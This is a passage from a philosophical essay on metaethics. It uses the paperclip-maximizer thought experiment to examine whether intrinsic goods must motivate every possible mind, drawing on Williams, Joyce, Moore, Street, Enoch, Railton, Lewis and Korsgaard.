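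So the variety of minds directly refutes only the claim that some goods move every mind, and it is hard to see why a good should have to do that. A severely depressed man may know that his friends matter and feel no pull toward them. If goods had to move every mind that understood them, his depression would show either that friendship was not good in itself or that he had stopped understanding it, and neither seems right. We could say that he no longer *fully* understands friendship. But if full understanding includes being moved, the paperclip maximizer doesn't fully understand friendship either, so it is no longer a counterexample.

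Someone who is more confident that friendship is good in itself than that anything good in itself must attract every mind can instead conclude that the requirement is false, as many realists do.

### Motivational internalism and the survey of philosophers

The claim that goods move every *rational* mind is more plausible, and it resembles motivational internalism. In *Kant's Analysis of Obligation*, Korsgaard finds internalism more plausible than externalism at first sight, because people expect moral judgments to have some influence on what they do.

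Internalism does not establish the requirement, however, because it applies only to minds that judge something to be good, and a rational paperclip maximizer might make no such judgments. To extend it to all rational minds, one would need to show that they would agree about what is good, which Smith tried and failed to do in *The Moral Problem*. Internalism also implies only *some* motivation, not a final goal.

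Philosophers are almost evenly divided about internalism. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23 percent of those invited. Of those who answered the question about moral motivation, 41.0 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism and 39.3 percent externalism. More favored moral realism (62.1 percent) than anti-realism (26.1 percent). Dung's figures came from the same survey but covered only specialists in metaethics. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, only 5.3 percent of those who answered a more detailed question accepted or leaned toward error theory.

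Opinion may have moved slightly against internalism. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* compares similar groups of departments in 2009 and 2020. Support for internalism fell from 34.9 to 29.6 percent, while support for externalism rose from 29.8 to 33.2 percent.

Bourget and Chalmers do not treat such figures as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on the truth. The survey also did not ask about the universality requirement, which an internalist can reject. But externalism would probably be less popular if most philosophers thought it obvious that goods must move everyone who recognizes them.

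### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams argued that people have reasons only when these connect with something they already care about. If he is right, a mind that cares about nothing connected with friendship has no reason to pursue it. Such a mind would then be a counterexample to the claim that friendship gives every mind a reason to pursue it, even though that claim seems to allow for minds that are indifferent to friendship.

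In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams uses "subjective motivational set" for everything that can move a person, including loyalties, emotional reactions and unselfish projects as well as ordinary desires. A person has an *internal* reason to do something if good deliberation starting from this set could motivate them to do it. Deliberation can correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle that contains petrol, even if he thinks it contains gin. It can also produce new desires, as when someone vividly imagines what a plan would be like.

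An *external* reason would exist whatever the person cared about. Williams takes his example from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family would not withdraw their claim if they learned that no amount of deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist. Williams argues against them roughly as follows:

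1. If family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason.
2. An external reason could not explain his enlisting by itself, because it would exist even if nothing moved him. He would at least have to come to believe in it.
3. He must also reach this belief by thinking correctly, and not just because his family's speeches carry him away. So the family's claim implies that rational deliberation would give him a motive to enlist.
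4. Deliberation has to start from the motives he already has. If it can lead from them to the army, he had an internal reason all along. If it cannot, the family's claim is false.

Williams concludes that the only real reasons are internal ones. Critics can still call someone cruel, selfish or imprudent, and they may be right. But Williams calls it "bluff" to say that someone is irrational for ignoring a reason unconnected with anything they care about.

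This supports the conclusion of the argument from possible minds in a second way. If whatever is good in itself gives every mind a reason to pursue it, and all reasons are internal, then every mind must be able to become motivated to pursue it, starting from what it already cares about. A paperclip maximizer cannot become motivated in this way to value friendship for its own sake, so friendship is not good in itself.

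Realists can object to step (3). Parfit would say that Owen just comes to believe that family tradition counts in favor of enlisting, and that this claim about reasons need not be translated into a claim about how he would deliberate. Parfit could add that the claim is false in this case. Korsgaard would object to step (4), since she thinks that being rational may itself involve motives that do not depend on a person's other desires. Williams's choice of example also helps him, because few readers think that Owen has any reason to enlist, while many think that Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people.

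Williams admits that no fixed line separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. This makes it hard to prove that a person has no reason to do something, because people may come to care about things in unexpected ways. There is much less room for doubt with a planner that has a single fixed utility function, so such a planner is a better example for Williams's theory than Owen is.

### Joyce on reasons that bind whatever one wants

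In *The Myth of Morality*, Richard Joyce turns the denial of external reasons into an argument for error theory. He begins with the Polynesian idea of *tapu*, a kind of pollution that could pass from objects to people and that rituals could remove. The islanders agreed about which things were tapu, but nothing was, because nothing carried this pollution. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could likewise point to a flame and say that phlogiston was escaping, although there was no phlogiston.

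Joyce thinks a concept fails in this way when one of its "non-negotiable" commitments is false. To test whether a commitment is non-negotiable, he imagines foreigners who use the word "schmogiston" much as those chemists used "phlogiston", but who deny that burning releases it. If that denial would stop us from translating their word as "phlogiston", then being released by burning is a non-negotiable part of our concept.

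According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce first considers motivational internalism, but he finds it implausible and doubts that anyone can show that morality depends on it. He concludes that morality's non-negotiable commitment is to reasons that people have regardless of what they want. We can withdraw the advice to go to bed if someone doesn't care about sleep, but we don't withdraw "Don't murder children" when someone replies that he enjoys it. Joyce then argues that all reasons depend on people's desires and interests, so the reasons morality requires do not exist.

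Mackie allowed that a stranger's agony can give me a reason to help, whether or not I want to, but only because of an institution, such as promising or chess. People created these institutions, and nobody is logically committed to joining one. He thought the error was to claim that such reasons hold independently of every institution.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), Joyce largely accepted Smith's early account of reasons but denied that fully informed and coherent people would all end up wanting the same things, because what they end up wanting depends on the desires they start with. The paperclip maximizer illustrates this dependence.

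Joyce's argument is stronger for moral obligation than for goodness. If we tell Caligula that he must not torture people but that he has no reason to stop, we seem to take back part of what we said. But a community might have a word that it applies to friendship and knowledge. Its members pursue these things for their own sakes, regret losing them, and think the world is better for containing them. They also agree that a paperclip maximizer has no reason to care about either. We would still naturally translate their word as "good in itself". By Joyce's own test, then, giving every mind a reason does not seem to be a non-negotiable part of being good in itself.

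Even the link between obligation and reasons is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conflict between three claims:

- People have a reason to do something only if it would serve one of their desires.
- If an action is wrong, people have a reason not to do it.
- Some actions are wrong for everyone, whatever they want.

Together, these claims imply that if ordering genocide served Hitler's desires and frustrated none of them, it both was and was not wrong. In 1972, Philippa Foot avoided this contradiction by rejecting the link between wrongness and reasons. On her view, Hitler's orders could be wrong even if he had no reason not to give them. Many philosophers would rather give up the claim that reasons depend on desires.

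The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rejects that claim too, but thinks Joyce was right to separate what people have reason to do from what it is rational for them to do, as Parfit also does. An abusive husband may have a reason to stop that he fails to recognize, which makes him cruel and insensitive rather than irrational. Defenders of external reasons can therefore drop the charge of irrationality, which Williams called bluff, and still hold that he has a reason to stop.

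### Arguments that would persuade every mind

Some people accept the universality requirement because they think any truth could, in principle, convince anyone. If some mind would never agree that suffering is bad, they conclude that its badness is just a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* undermines this reasoning by showing that its standard for truth is too strict.

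Yudkowsky assumes that minds are physical systems. Suppose a machine accepts an argument by having one of its transistors put out +3 volts at a certain moment. Engineers could build a nearly identical machine in which, at that moment, a little gray man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and changes the output to −3 volts, so the machine does not accept the argument. They could do this for any argument, so no argument convinces every possible mind.

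He also argues from numbers. If we consider only minds that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about all of them has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This proves less than the trapdoor does, because some claims, such as that no mind can draw a round square, hold however many minds there are.

The trapdoor shows that some machine will fail to assent, but that machine may have failed to finish thinking rather than understood the argument and rejected it. Premise (1) requires minds that fully understand a good and do not pursue it, so it needs better examples.

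Yudkowsky's reasoning applies to factual beliefs as well as to ethics. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A mind that follows Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, adds one to the number of red balls drawn and two to the total, which gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Another mind could start with different assumptions about the barrel, update on the same draws by the same laws of probability, and arrive at 2/7.

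A valid argument need not persuade every mind either. Lewis Carroll wrote a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts "If A, then B" and accepts A, but will not accept B. Achilles persuades it to accept a further premise, that if both of these are true then B must be true. The tortoise still does not accept B, and adding more premises never helps.

Yudkowsky concludes that validity, rationality and objectivity cannot depend on persuading every physically possible mind. If they did, there would be no fact about the age of the Earth, since some possible mind would believe it formed last Thursday whatever the evidence. There would also be no fact about whether anything is good in itself, so people who defend premise (2) this way would undermine their own conclusion.

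The comparison with arithmetic and science removes one reason for accepting the universality requirement, the idea that every truth must persuade everyone. It leaves Mackie's reason in place, because he thought that goodness in particular would have to include a demand, which numbers and planets do not.

### What an indifferent mind gets wrong

The comparison also has limits. Suppose a mind rejects induction and expects the future to be unlike the past. Every hot stove it has touched has burned it, so it expects the next one to be cool. No argument will change its mind, because it can reply that its method has always failed and is therefore due to succeed. But its predictions keep failing, and it gets burned each time. A mind that is indifferent to suffering could correctly predict everything that happens, including exactly who will scream and for how long.

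A mind that is indifferent to suffering might deny that suffering is bad. If it is a fact that suffering is bad, this mind has a false belief, much like someone who rejects a theorem. Externalists think a mind could also agree that suffering is bad and still not care. That mind need not have any false belief, and its fault, if it has one, is in what it wants. The comparison with mathematics does not help in this second case, because someone who understands and accepts a theorem has nothing further to get right about it.

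If the mind denies that suffering is bad, no failed prediction will correct it, but this does not prove that there is no fact of the matter. A mistaken belief about how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died will probably never lead to a failed prediction either. We know what sort of fact this is, however, because someone could have counted the hairs. There is no comparably uncontroversial way to check whether suffering is bad. Rachels would say that the mind could find out by being in agony, while an error theorist would say that it would learn only how much it disliked agony.

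Skeptics about value can make a better comparison by leaving out minds that reason badly. Yudkowsky says that physics helps even with making paperclips. If so, minds that are good at prediction should come to agree about physics, but they will not come to agree about what to want if goals can vary freely. This difference may seem to show that there are facts about physics but not about value.

However, we selected these minds for their skill at prediction. If we instead selected minds for their ability to recognize what is worth wanting, they might agree about friendship. But this runs into Smith's circle, since we could not identify such minds without first deciding what is worth wanting. By contrast, we can test a mind's predictions by waiting to see what happens.

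## Value that does not depend on what anyone wants

If goodness doesn't have to attract every mind, friendship can be good in itself even though a paperclip maximizer doesn't care about it. But moral realists who say this still have to explain what this goodness is, if it doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and how anyone could know about it. G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) is the best-known attempt.

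### Moore's open question

Moore thought goodness was a simple property, like yellow, that nobody could define in other terms. We can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but we can't explain yellow this way to someone who has never seen it.

Moore's main argument begins with the definition of "good" as "pleasant". If that definition were correct, "Pleasure is good" would mean only that pleasure is pleasure, and nobody who knew that an experience was pleasant could sensibly ask whether it was good. But people do ask this, and they seem to be asking a real question. Moore found the same problem with defining "good" as "what we desire to desire", and expected it with any other definition in terms of what science studies. He concluded that goodness is a further property, distinct from all of these.

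We can apply Moore's open-question test to the universality requirement. "Every mind that understood this would pursue it, but is it good?" seems to be an open question. So does "Some minds would be indifferent to this, but is it good anyway?" If both are open, the requirement isn't true by definition. Mackie would have disagreed, since he thought "to-be-pursuedness" was part of the idea of an objective good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore remarked that we "hardly ever" think something good without having some attitude of will toward it, but denied that this was always so.

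The most influential objection to Moore is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. "Is water H2O?" was once an open question too, and chemists answered it by experiment. Goodness might therefore be pleasure, even if the two words differ in meaning. Parfit replied that the idea of water has a gap for chemistry to fill, because water is whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves. He thought the idea of goodness had no such gap.

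Philosophers still disagree about Moore's argument. It strongly supports the claim that "good" doesn't mean "wanted", but gives weaker support to the claim that goodness is a property of its own. It also doesn't show that anything is good, because an error theorist can agree with everything Moore says about the meaning of the word and still hold that nothing has the property.

### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

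To find out which things are good in themselves, Moore proposed imagining each one existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. This removes any value that a thing has because of its effects. (It would also remove the value of Lincoln's pen, which depends on its history.)

Moore's most famous use of this test was against Henry Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could contemplate. Moore asks his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever can see. One has the most beautiful mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars they can think of, all in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth that contains everything they find most disgusting. Moore thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to bring it about if we could do no greater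 good.

Many of Moore's readers were not convinced. It is hard to imagine the two worlds without imagining how they look, so a preference for the beautiful one may just be a reaction to the picture. The instructions also rely on human taste. An intelligent dung beetle that followed them might put the filth in the beautiful world. Moore could say that either we or the beetle would be wrong about what is beautiful, but we couldn't use his test to find out which.

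Moore himself came to doubt the example. Later in the same book he said that beauty on its own has little value and may have none. In *Ethics* (1912) he held that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness.

This was a smaller concession for a realist than it seems, because value can require a mind without depending on what any mind wants. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose admiring something beautiful has a value of 2 on its own, and the existence of beauty has a value of 0. When someone admires beauty that really exists, the combination may add another 5, for a total of 7. The extra 5 requires a conscious admirer, but on Moore's view it would exist even if no mind had ever made such experiences its goal.

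Moore also described what is good in itself as what "ought to exist". In *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, Darwall (2003) objects that this is too narrow. People who care about a friend for her own sake need not think that she ought to go on existing, for example if she faces a miserable decline from a terminal illness. He also argues that some of our reasons come from claims we make on one another, not from how good a state of the world would be. This point is compatible with Moore's kind of value, but it means that an agent could not work out everything it had reason to do from a complete list of what ought to exist.

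### What it is fitting to value

Other philosophers have tried to explain goodness in terms of attitudes, so that a thing is good in itself if it is fitting to value it for its own sake. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) traces this analysis to Franz Brentano, who in 1889 called the good "that which is worthy of love". C. D. Broad suggested in 1930 that calling a thing good might mean that desire for it would be fitting in any mind that knew its non-ethical qualities well enough.

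Broad says only that desire would be *fitting* in any such mind, not that every such mind would have it. His suggestion therefore differs from the universality requirement, though the two sound similar. Laughter is a fitting response to a funny joke even when the audience stays silent. Likewise, friendship would be no less good if a paperclip maximizer understood it and didn't want it, though the maximizer would fail to respond as it should.

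Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think the analysis makes value less mysterious. If "good" means "such that one should value it", it is not strange that people should value what is good. This only partly answers Mackie, who would ask how any attitude could be fitting for a mind regardless of what that mind cared about.

The analysis has trouble with reasons of the wrong kind. Suppose an evil demon threatens to make you suffer severely unless you value him for his own sake. You seem to have an excellent reason to value him, but this doesn't make him good. A natural reply is that the threat is a reason to *have* the attitude, and only reasons that come from the attitude's object count. But the demon punishes people for not valuing him, so the threat can be redescribed as a fact about him.

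Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen prefer a different answer, that the right kind of reason must both justify the attitude and be what the person values the thing *for*. People admire a brave friend for her courage, but someone who managed to admire the demon would hardly admire him for his threat. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find that this answer works in most cases but seems to fail in a few special ones, and they are unsure whether the problem has a solution.

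Krister Bykvist raised the opposite problem in *No Good Fit* (2009), with cases where something is good but nobody could fittingly favor it. If happy egrets are a good thing, then presumably it is also good that there are happy egrets and nobody who welcomes this. But nobody could welcome that situation, because it would not exist if anyone did. If welcoming something only requires believing that it is so, someone could welcome the situation, but their belief would always be false.

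Francesco Orsi replies in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* (2013) that we can still contemplate such a situation and favor it in thought. Moore's readers do this when they prefer a world that nobody will ever see. The reply is reasonable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that restricting the analysis to favoring things in thought leaves out some natural responses to good things, such as taking pleasure in them or bringing them about.

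A realist can believe in value that is independent of desire without solving these problems. The philosopher Brand Blanshard thought it was fitting to value things *because* they were good, which makes goodness more basic than fittingness. If he was right, the demon and the egrets are problems for a definition of goodness that a realist doesn't need.

### Whether anything is just plain good

Moore, Brentano and Broad all assume that things can be good without being good of a kind or good for someone. Peter Geach rejected this, and one of his arguments compares yellow birds with good singers. A yellow bird is a yellow animal, since birds are animals, but a good singer may not be a good person, even though singers are people. Judith Jarvis Thomson allowed that things can be good in ways that don't involve a kind, but insisted that everything good is good in *some* way. She would ask Moore in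 what way his beautiful world is better than the heap of filth.

Michael Zimmerman answers both Geach and Thomson. He argues that Geach's tests are less straightforward than they look and don't reveal an important difference between "good" and "yellow". The word "small" also shows that the second test proves little. A small elephant is not a small animal, yet the elephant has a definite size that doesn't depend on what we compare it with. Zimmerman replies to Thomson, much as Tucker does, that Moore was talking about one particular way of being good. He adds that this way is a moral one, and that we are morally required to favor things with intrinsic value.

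Philosophers have continued this dispute with evidence about language. In 2015, Mahrad Almotahari and Adam Hosein revived Geach's challenge. In 2024, Poppy Mankowitz argued that English has two senses of "good" and that the moral sense is not relative to any kind, standard or end. Such evidence can show that Moore's claims make sense, but not that they are true. If Geach is right, nothing would be good in itself in Moore's sense even if every possible mind loved friendship, so the argument from possible minds is unnecessary.

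### Reasons that hold for minds they never move

Most realists of Moore's kind now write about reasons more than about goodness. David Enoch, the critic of constitutivism, defends what he calls Robust Realism. Björnsson and Francén Olinder describe it in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism* as the view that there are objective, absolute and irreducible truths about what is right and what people have reason to do. Parfit's claim that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony is meant to be a truth of this kind. On such a view, Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people even if no amount of thinking would lead him to care about it.

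Realists disagree about whether these truths require anything extra to exist. *The despair of normative realism bot* quotes Parfit's statement that they have "no ontological implications", meaning that they can be true without any special properties existing, in space and time or anywhere else. Enoch acknowledges that his view adds something to what exists. Parfit's view assumes less, but it is harder to explain what makes these truths true on his view.

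Enoch's main argument for believing in reasons that don't depend on what anyone wants, as Worsnip explains, is that people can't deliberate without them. Physicists are justified in believing in certain particles because they need them to explain what they observe. Similarly, a woman deciding between two careers wants to find out which one she has more reason to choose, and tossing a coin would not answer her question. Enoch challenges his opponents to say why we should believe in what we need for explanation but not in what we need for deliberation.

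One answer is that the physicists' observations would be surprising if there were no such particles, while it would not be surprising for people to deliberate in a world without truths about reasons, as long as they believed there were some. A shipwrecked sailor's need for nearby land is not evidence that there is any. Enoch can reply that this answer already assumes that only explanation can give grounds for belief. Even so, his argument would give no grounds for believing in such truths to a planner that simply calculated which act led to the most paperclips, because the planner never deliberates in the way he describes.

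### The Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks how human beings could have come to know such truths, if there are any, given how they came to have their values. She begins with judgments that people in most cultures accept, such as that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay those who treat us well. Evolution easily explains these judgments, since creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants.

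Street thinks natural selection gave people simple tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its young, rather than opinions about ethics. In her view, these tendencies influenced what people came to believe when they could reflect. With other tendencies, we would have had other values. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that killing another male's offspring was called for, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like the social insects, we might think our own survival good only so far as it helped the community.

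She then asks realists whether these evolutionary pressures are related to the independent truths about value. If they say no, our values are like a boat bound for Bermuda but steered only by wind and tides, which would get there only by luck. Most of our judgments about value would then probably be wrong, which Street finds far-fetched.

A realist may answer that people can correct for evolution's influence by reflecting on their values, as they have for thousands of years. Street replies that we can assess a value only by relying on other values we hold. If evolution distorted them all, the values we use to make corrections are distorted too.

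If realists say there is a relation, Street thinks they must hold that evolution favored our ancestors for recognizing the truth about value. Parfit suggested that people may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a rival is better. According to the rival, valuing things in certain ways helped our ancestors because it made them respond to situations in useful ways, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them, whether or not the thought was true.

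Street gives three reasons to prefer this explanation. It is simpler, because it does not rely on truths about value. It is clearer, because we can see why it helps to notice a fire or a predator, which can harm us, but not why it would help to notice a truth about value, which cannot. It also explains more. People tend to favor their own group over outsiders, which probably helped our ancestors, though many of us now think it is a mistake. Someone who says that we evolved to see the truth about value has no good explanation for that tendency.

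Street admits that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative, but her argument depends only on their broad outline. It is a better argument against realism than the one from possible minds, because it does not rely on the universality requirement. Street can allow that some minds might not care about real goods, and still ask how the minds that do care about them could know that they are good.

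### Enoch's reply

Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) summarizes the problem as Enoch sees it. Robust realists think that our moral beliefs match moral truths to some extent, but they also think that these truths don't depend on our judgments and don't cause anything. They therefore need to explain the match.

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) explains the match between our beliefs about value and the truth about value as a "pre-established harmony". The phrase comes from Leibniz, who compared mind and body to two clocks that agree because their maker set them both correctly, although neither affects the other. Enoch replaces the clockmaker with evolution, which pushed our ancestors toward values that helped them survive and reproduce. He says survival is at least somewhat good, so those values were roughly correct, even though the truth about value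 had no effect on what our ancestors believed.

Enoch's reply accepts Street's evolutionary story but denies that the match between our value judgments and the truth is an accident. But it assumes that survival is good, which is one of the judgments in doubt. His defenders can point out that we can't show our eyes are reliable without using our senses either. If we may not rely on any judgment about value, of course we can't show that our values are correct.

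That answer has some merit, but an eye test can reveal that someone sees badly, whereas Enoch's explanation would seem to succeed for any creature that approved of whatever had shaped it. A philosopher among the social insects could say that the growth of the colony is good, that evolution favored insects that served the colony, and that insect values are therefore roughly correct. A reflective paperclip maximizer could say that paperclips are good, that its designers built it to value them, and that it was lucky to have those designers. If these creatures disagree about the same facts, they can't all be right, yet each could give the same kind of explanation for why it was right.

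The goodness of survival also explains only a rough match between our evolved values and what is objectively valuable. Favoring one's own group probably helped our ancestors survive too, so a realist still has to explain how we can tell by reflection which of our evolved values to give up.

A realist can insist that other minds' mistakes don't undermine what we know. Dreamers may be certain that they are awake, but this doesn't usually give people who are awake a reason to doubt that they are. Likewise, humans may know that suffering is bad even if a paperclip maximizer is equally confident that it doesn't matter. But dreamers who wake up can usually tell that they were dreaming. Neither we nor the maximizer can expect to discover a mistake about value that way, because each of us would judge any new experience by the values we already have.

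Pain may be an exception. If Rachels is right that people learn that pain is bad by feeling it, they have evidence that a mind without feelings lacks. But a creature that experienced its injuries as bad would have been more likely to survive than one that did not, whether or not the injuries really were bad, so Street's question applies here too. She also argues separately against a realist view of the badness of pain.

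Even if no realist can answer Street, some things might still be good in themselves without anyone being able to know which. Street rejects realism because she is more confident that many of our value judgments are true than that their truth is independent of us. A realist who cares more about independence could instead accept a good deal of ignorance about value.

### Whether knowing what is good would settle what to do

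Philosophers have recently asked what this independence would be worth even to someone who knew the truth. The discussion starts from another of Street's examples, in which two communities use the word "good" for different natural properties. If each community's attitudes fix what its word means, the two are not disagreeing about goodness, and Street says no standard independent of both makes one use better. Timothy Williamson, in *Good as Usual* (2025), asks why both communities could not still be stating mind-independent truths, since they may be talking about different things.

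Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees with Williamson but thinks that realists wanted more. Suppose we know that we *ought* to kill one person to save five, and also that we "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" is his term for the other community's standard. We still have to decide whether to kill the one. Adding that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do.

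He argues that it also doesn't help if our word picks out a property that is more fundamental in nature. In an example he borrows from Matti Eklund, two communities mean different things by "tasty". One likes food that contains a certain chemical element, so its word picks out the more fundamental property, but nobody would conclude that this community has better taste in food.

Clarke-Doane thinks realism is true, and even "cheap", but he also thinks that knowing such truths never by itself settles what to do. A realist can answer that this asks too much of any truth. People who know the facts still have to decide, just as Lewis Carroll's tortoise could accept the premises of an argument without accepting its conclusion. On this view, if we really ought to save the five, someone who knows this and asks what to do already has an answer and only needs to act on it.

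Clarke-Doane would say that acting on such value takes a commitment, which is not one more piece of knowledge. This seems right for a paperclip maximizer. It might know that friendship is good and that it ought to care about friends. It might also know what it "ought" to do by a standard that counts only paperclips, and follow that standard without getting any fact wrong. A realist may be right that this is the wrong standard, but the maximizer could agree and go on making paperclips.

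## Value that depends on the one who values

Many philosophers think that what is valuable depends on those who value it. On their theories, friendship can be good for its own sake for human beings without meeting a realist's standard or being good for every possible mind.

Something can be good only *for* a particular person and still be good as an end, because "For whom is it good?" and "Is it good as an end or as a means?" are separate questions. Insulin is good for diabetics, but only as a means. Relief from a headache is good as an end for the person who has the headache, even if nobody else has one.

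Suppose Maya's old friend Ruth is in hospital. Maya visits because she cares about Ruth, and she would want Ruth to recover even if they could never meet again. Maya then meets a paperclip maximizer that knows everything she knows about friendship and is indifferent to it. Ruth's recovery is still one of Maya's ends, and the maximizer's indifference doesn't show that she was really after something else.

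Maya's concern for Ruth also need not be self-interested. Ruth's recovery may be valuable from Maya's standpoint because Maya cares about Ruth, just as a melody may be valuable because a listener likes it, but Maya still cares about Ruth and not about her own feelings.

Kahane sets out an argument against all such theories. If mattering is the same thing as mattering objectively, and nothing matters objectively, then nothing matters. He notes that few metaethicists explicitly accept both claims, though there are strong arguments for each. Philosophers who think that value depends on valuers reject the first claim, so they need another account of what mattering is.

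### What a better-informed self would want

People often want things that harm them, which is a problem for the simplest account of what is good for people, that it is whatever they want. Railton's 1986 essay, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), corrects for this. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse.

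Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. We ask what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which can differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for a doctor's advice, but he might want Lonnie to seek it. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so these are good for Lonnie. They are good for him because of the facts behind this imaginary wish, such as Lonnie's dehydration, not because of the wish itself.

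Lonnie can therefore be wrong about what is good for him, and he can also learn. He happens to drink some 7-Up, feels better, and after several such trips comes to like clear drinks when he is ill. Railton thinks people's wants often move toward their interests in this way, though not reliably.

Clear fluids are good for a person only as a means. But Railton also calls something *intrinsically* good for a person if it is in that person's interest without reference to any of their other interests. He adds that people differ, so we need not assume that they all have the same intrinsic interests. This theory therefore defines intrinsic goodness relative to a person. Railton says that the value he has in mind is "human value, and exists only because humans do", although the facts that make it up are as objective as facts about stones.

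If a fully informed Maya would want the actual Maya to care about Ruth for Ruth's own sake, then their friendship is intrinsically good for Maya. The maximizer makes no mistake by ignoring friendship, because no amount of information would lead it to want friends for itself. It would be mistaken only if it denied that friendship was good for Maya. Maya could also be mistaken about whether the friendship is good for her, for instance if Ruth had been deceiving her for years.

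Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that so much information might change a person's character, and that it is then unclear why the changed person's wishes should have authority over the original person. Railton's adviser has to think about Lonnie's life as Lonnie would live it, which partly answers the objection. But if knowing everything made Maya-Plus cold and detached, Maya could reasonably ignore her advice about friendship.

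In 1989 David Lewis proposed a related theory of what is valuable in general, not just what is good for one person. He held that something is a value if *we* would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. He took valuing something to be wanting to want it, so his theory descends from the definition Moore rejected.

Lewis deliberately left open who "we" are. He thought that when people call something a value, they begin with a claim about all mankind and are ready to narrow it if it fails, perhaps to most people, to the two people talking, or to the speaker alone. Maya could tell the maximizer that friendship is a value and then, on discovering what the maximizer was like, narrow her claim to human beings. Her claim would still be true of the people she normally talks to.

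Lewis conceded to Mackie that, strictly speaking, people expect a value to be more than something we are disposed to value, since it is a matter of luck that we are disposed to value friendship and not seasickness. But he thought that what we are disposed to value comes close enough to deserve the name. This is a reasonable way to treat a word whose users expect too much of it. People once expected atoms to be indivisible, and when physicists split them, they did not conclude that atoms don't exist.

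### What follows from one's own values

Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes Street's 2008 definition of constructivism. On this definition, what makes something a reason for a person is that the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" the person's other judgments about reasons. Street's view does not appeal to a better-informed adviser.

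Suppose Maya is tired on Sunday and decides she has no reason to visit her friend Ruth in the hospital. She also thinks people should turn up when their friends are frightened, and she knows that Ruth is frightened and has no other visitors. Her judgment about Sunday is false because it conflicts with the rest of what she thinks, and we can show this without appealing to anyone else's values.

The maximizer has no judgments from which a reason to care about Ruth would follow. According to Street, it therefore has no such reason, and neither it nor Maya is mistaken. Korsgaard, also a constructivist, would deny that a reflective agent's reasons can vary this much, because she thinks choosing anything commits an agent to valuing humanity.

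Street thinks this kind of theory also avoids her Darwinian dilemma for realists. If evolution shaped our values, and what is valuable for us follows from those values, then it is no coincidence that we are often right about what is valuable. People can still be wrong about much of it, since they may not see what follows from their own values.

The theory is harder to apply when someone's values conflict. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that constructivists then have to say, implausibly, that the person has no reason for any of the options. Suppose Maya judges that she ought to stay near Ruth and that she ought to take a job abroad. If each judgment counts against the other, neither may withstand scrutiny, and she would have no reason to do either. It would be more natural to say that she has a reason for each. Street could give priority to the more deeply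 held judgment, but that wouldn't help if Maya held both equally deeply.

It is also unclear what Maya means if she tells the maximizer that it ought to care about Ruth. In *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to give "ought" a precise meaning on which people's practical commitments make such claims true. Whether Maya's claim is true then depends on whose commitments count, because the maximizer's indifference is a terrible defect by her commitments but not by its own. Constructivists normally use the commitments of the one who has to act, and on that reading her claim is false.

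### Good for someone

In her 2025 manuscript, Korsgaard argues that goodness is a relation, like being taller than someone. On her view, everything good is good for someone, by which she mainly means a human being or an animal, so value came into existence with life.

Moore had the opposite view. He thought that if a thing is "good for" you, this can only mean that it is good in itself and you have it, or that it is good that you have it. Korsgaard replies that a carrot is good for a rabbit because of what rabbits need. If the carrot were just good, and the rabbit happened to have it, then it would also be good for a cat to have one. Similarly, friendship is good for people because it answers to something in their nature, and it isn't good for a solitary animal such as a tortoise. (She admits in a footnote that a tortoise called Mzee did make friends with an orphaned hippopotamus.)

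Someone might object that a thing must exist before it can belong to you, so good things must exist before anyone can have them. Korsgaard answers with Aristotle's remark that a dead hand is a hand only in name, because a hand can do what hands do only as part of a living body. In her view, something is likewise a good only if it is related to someone in the right way.

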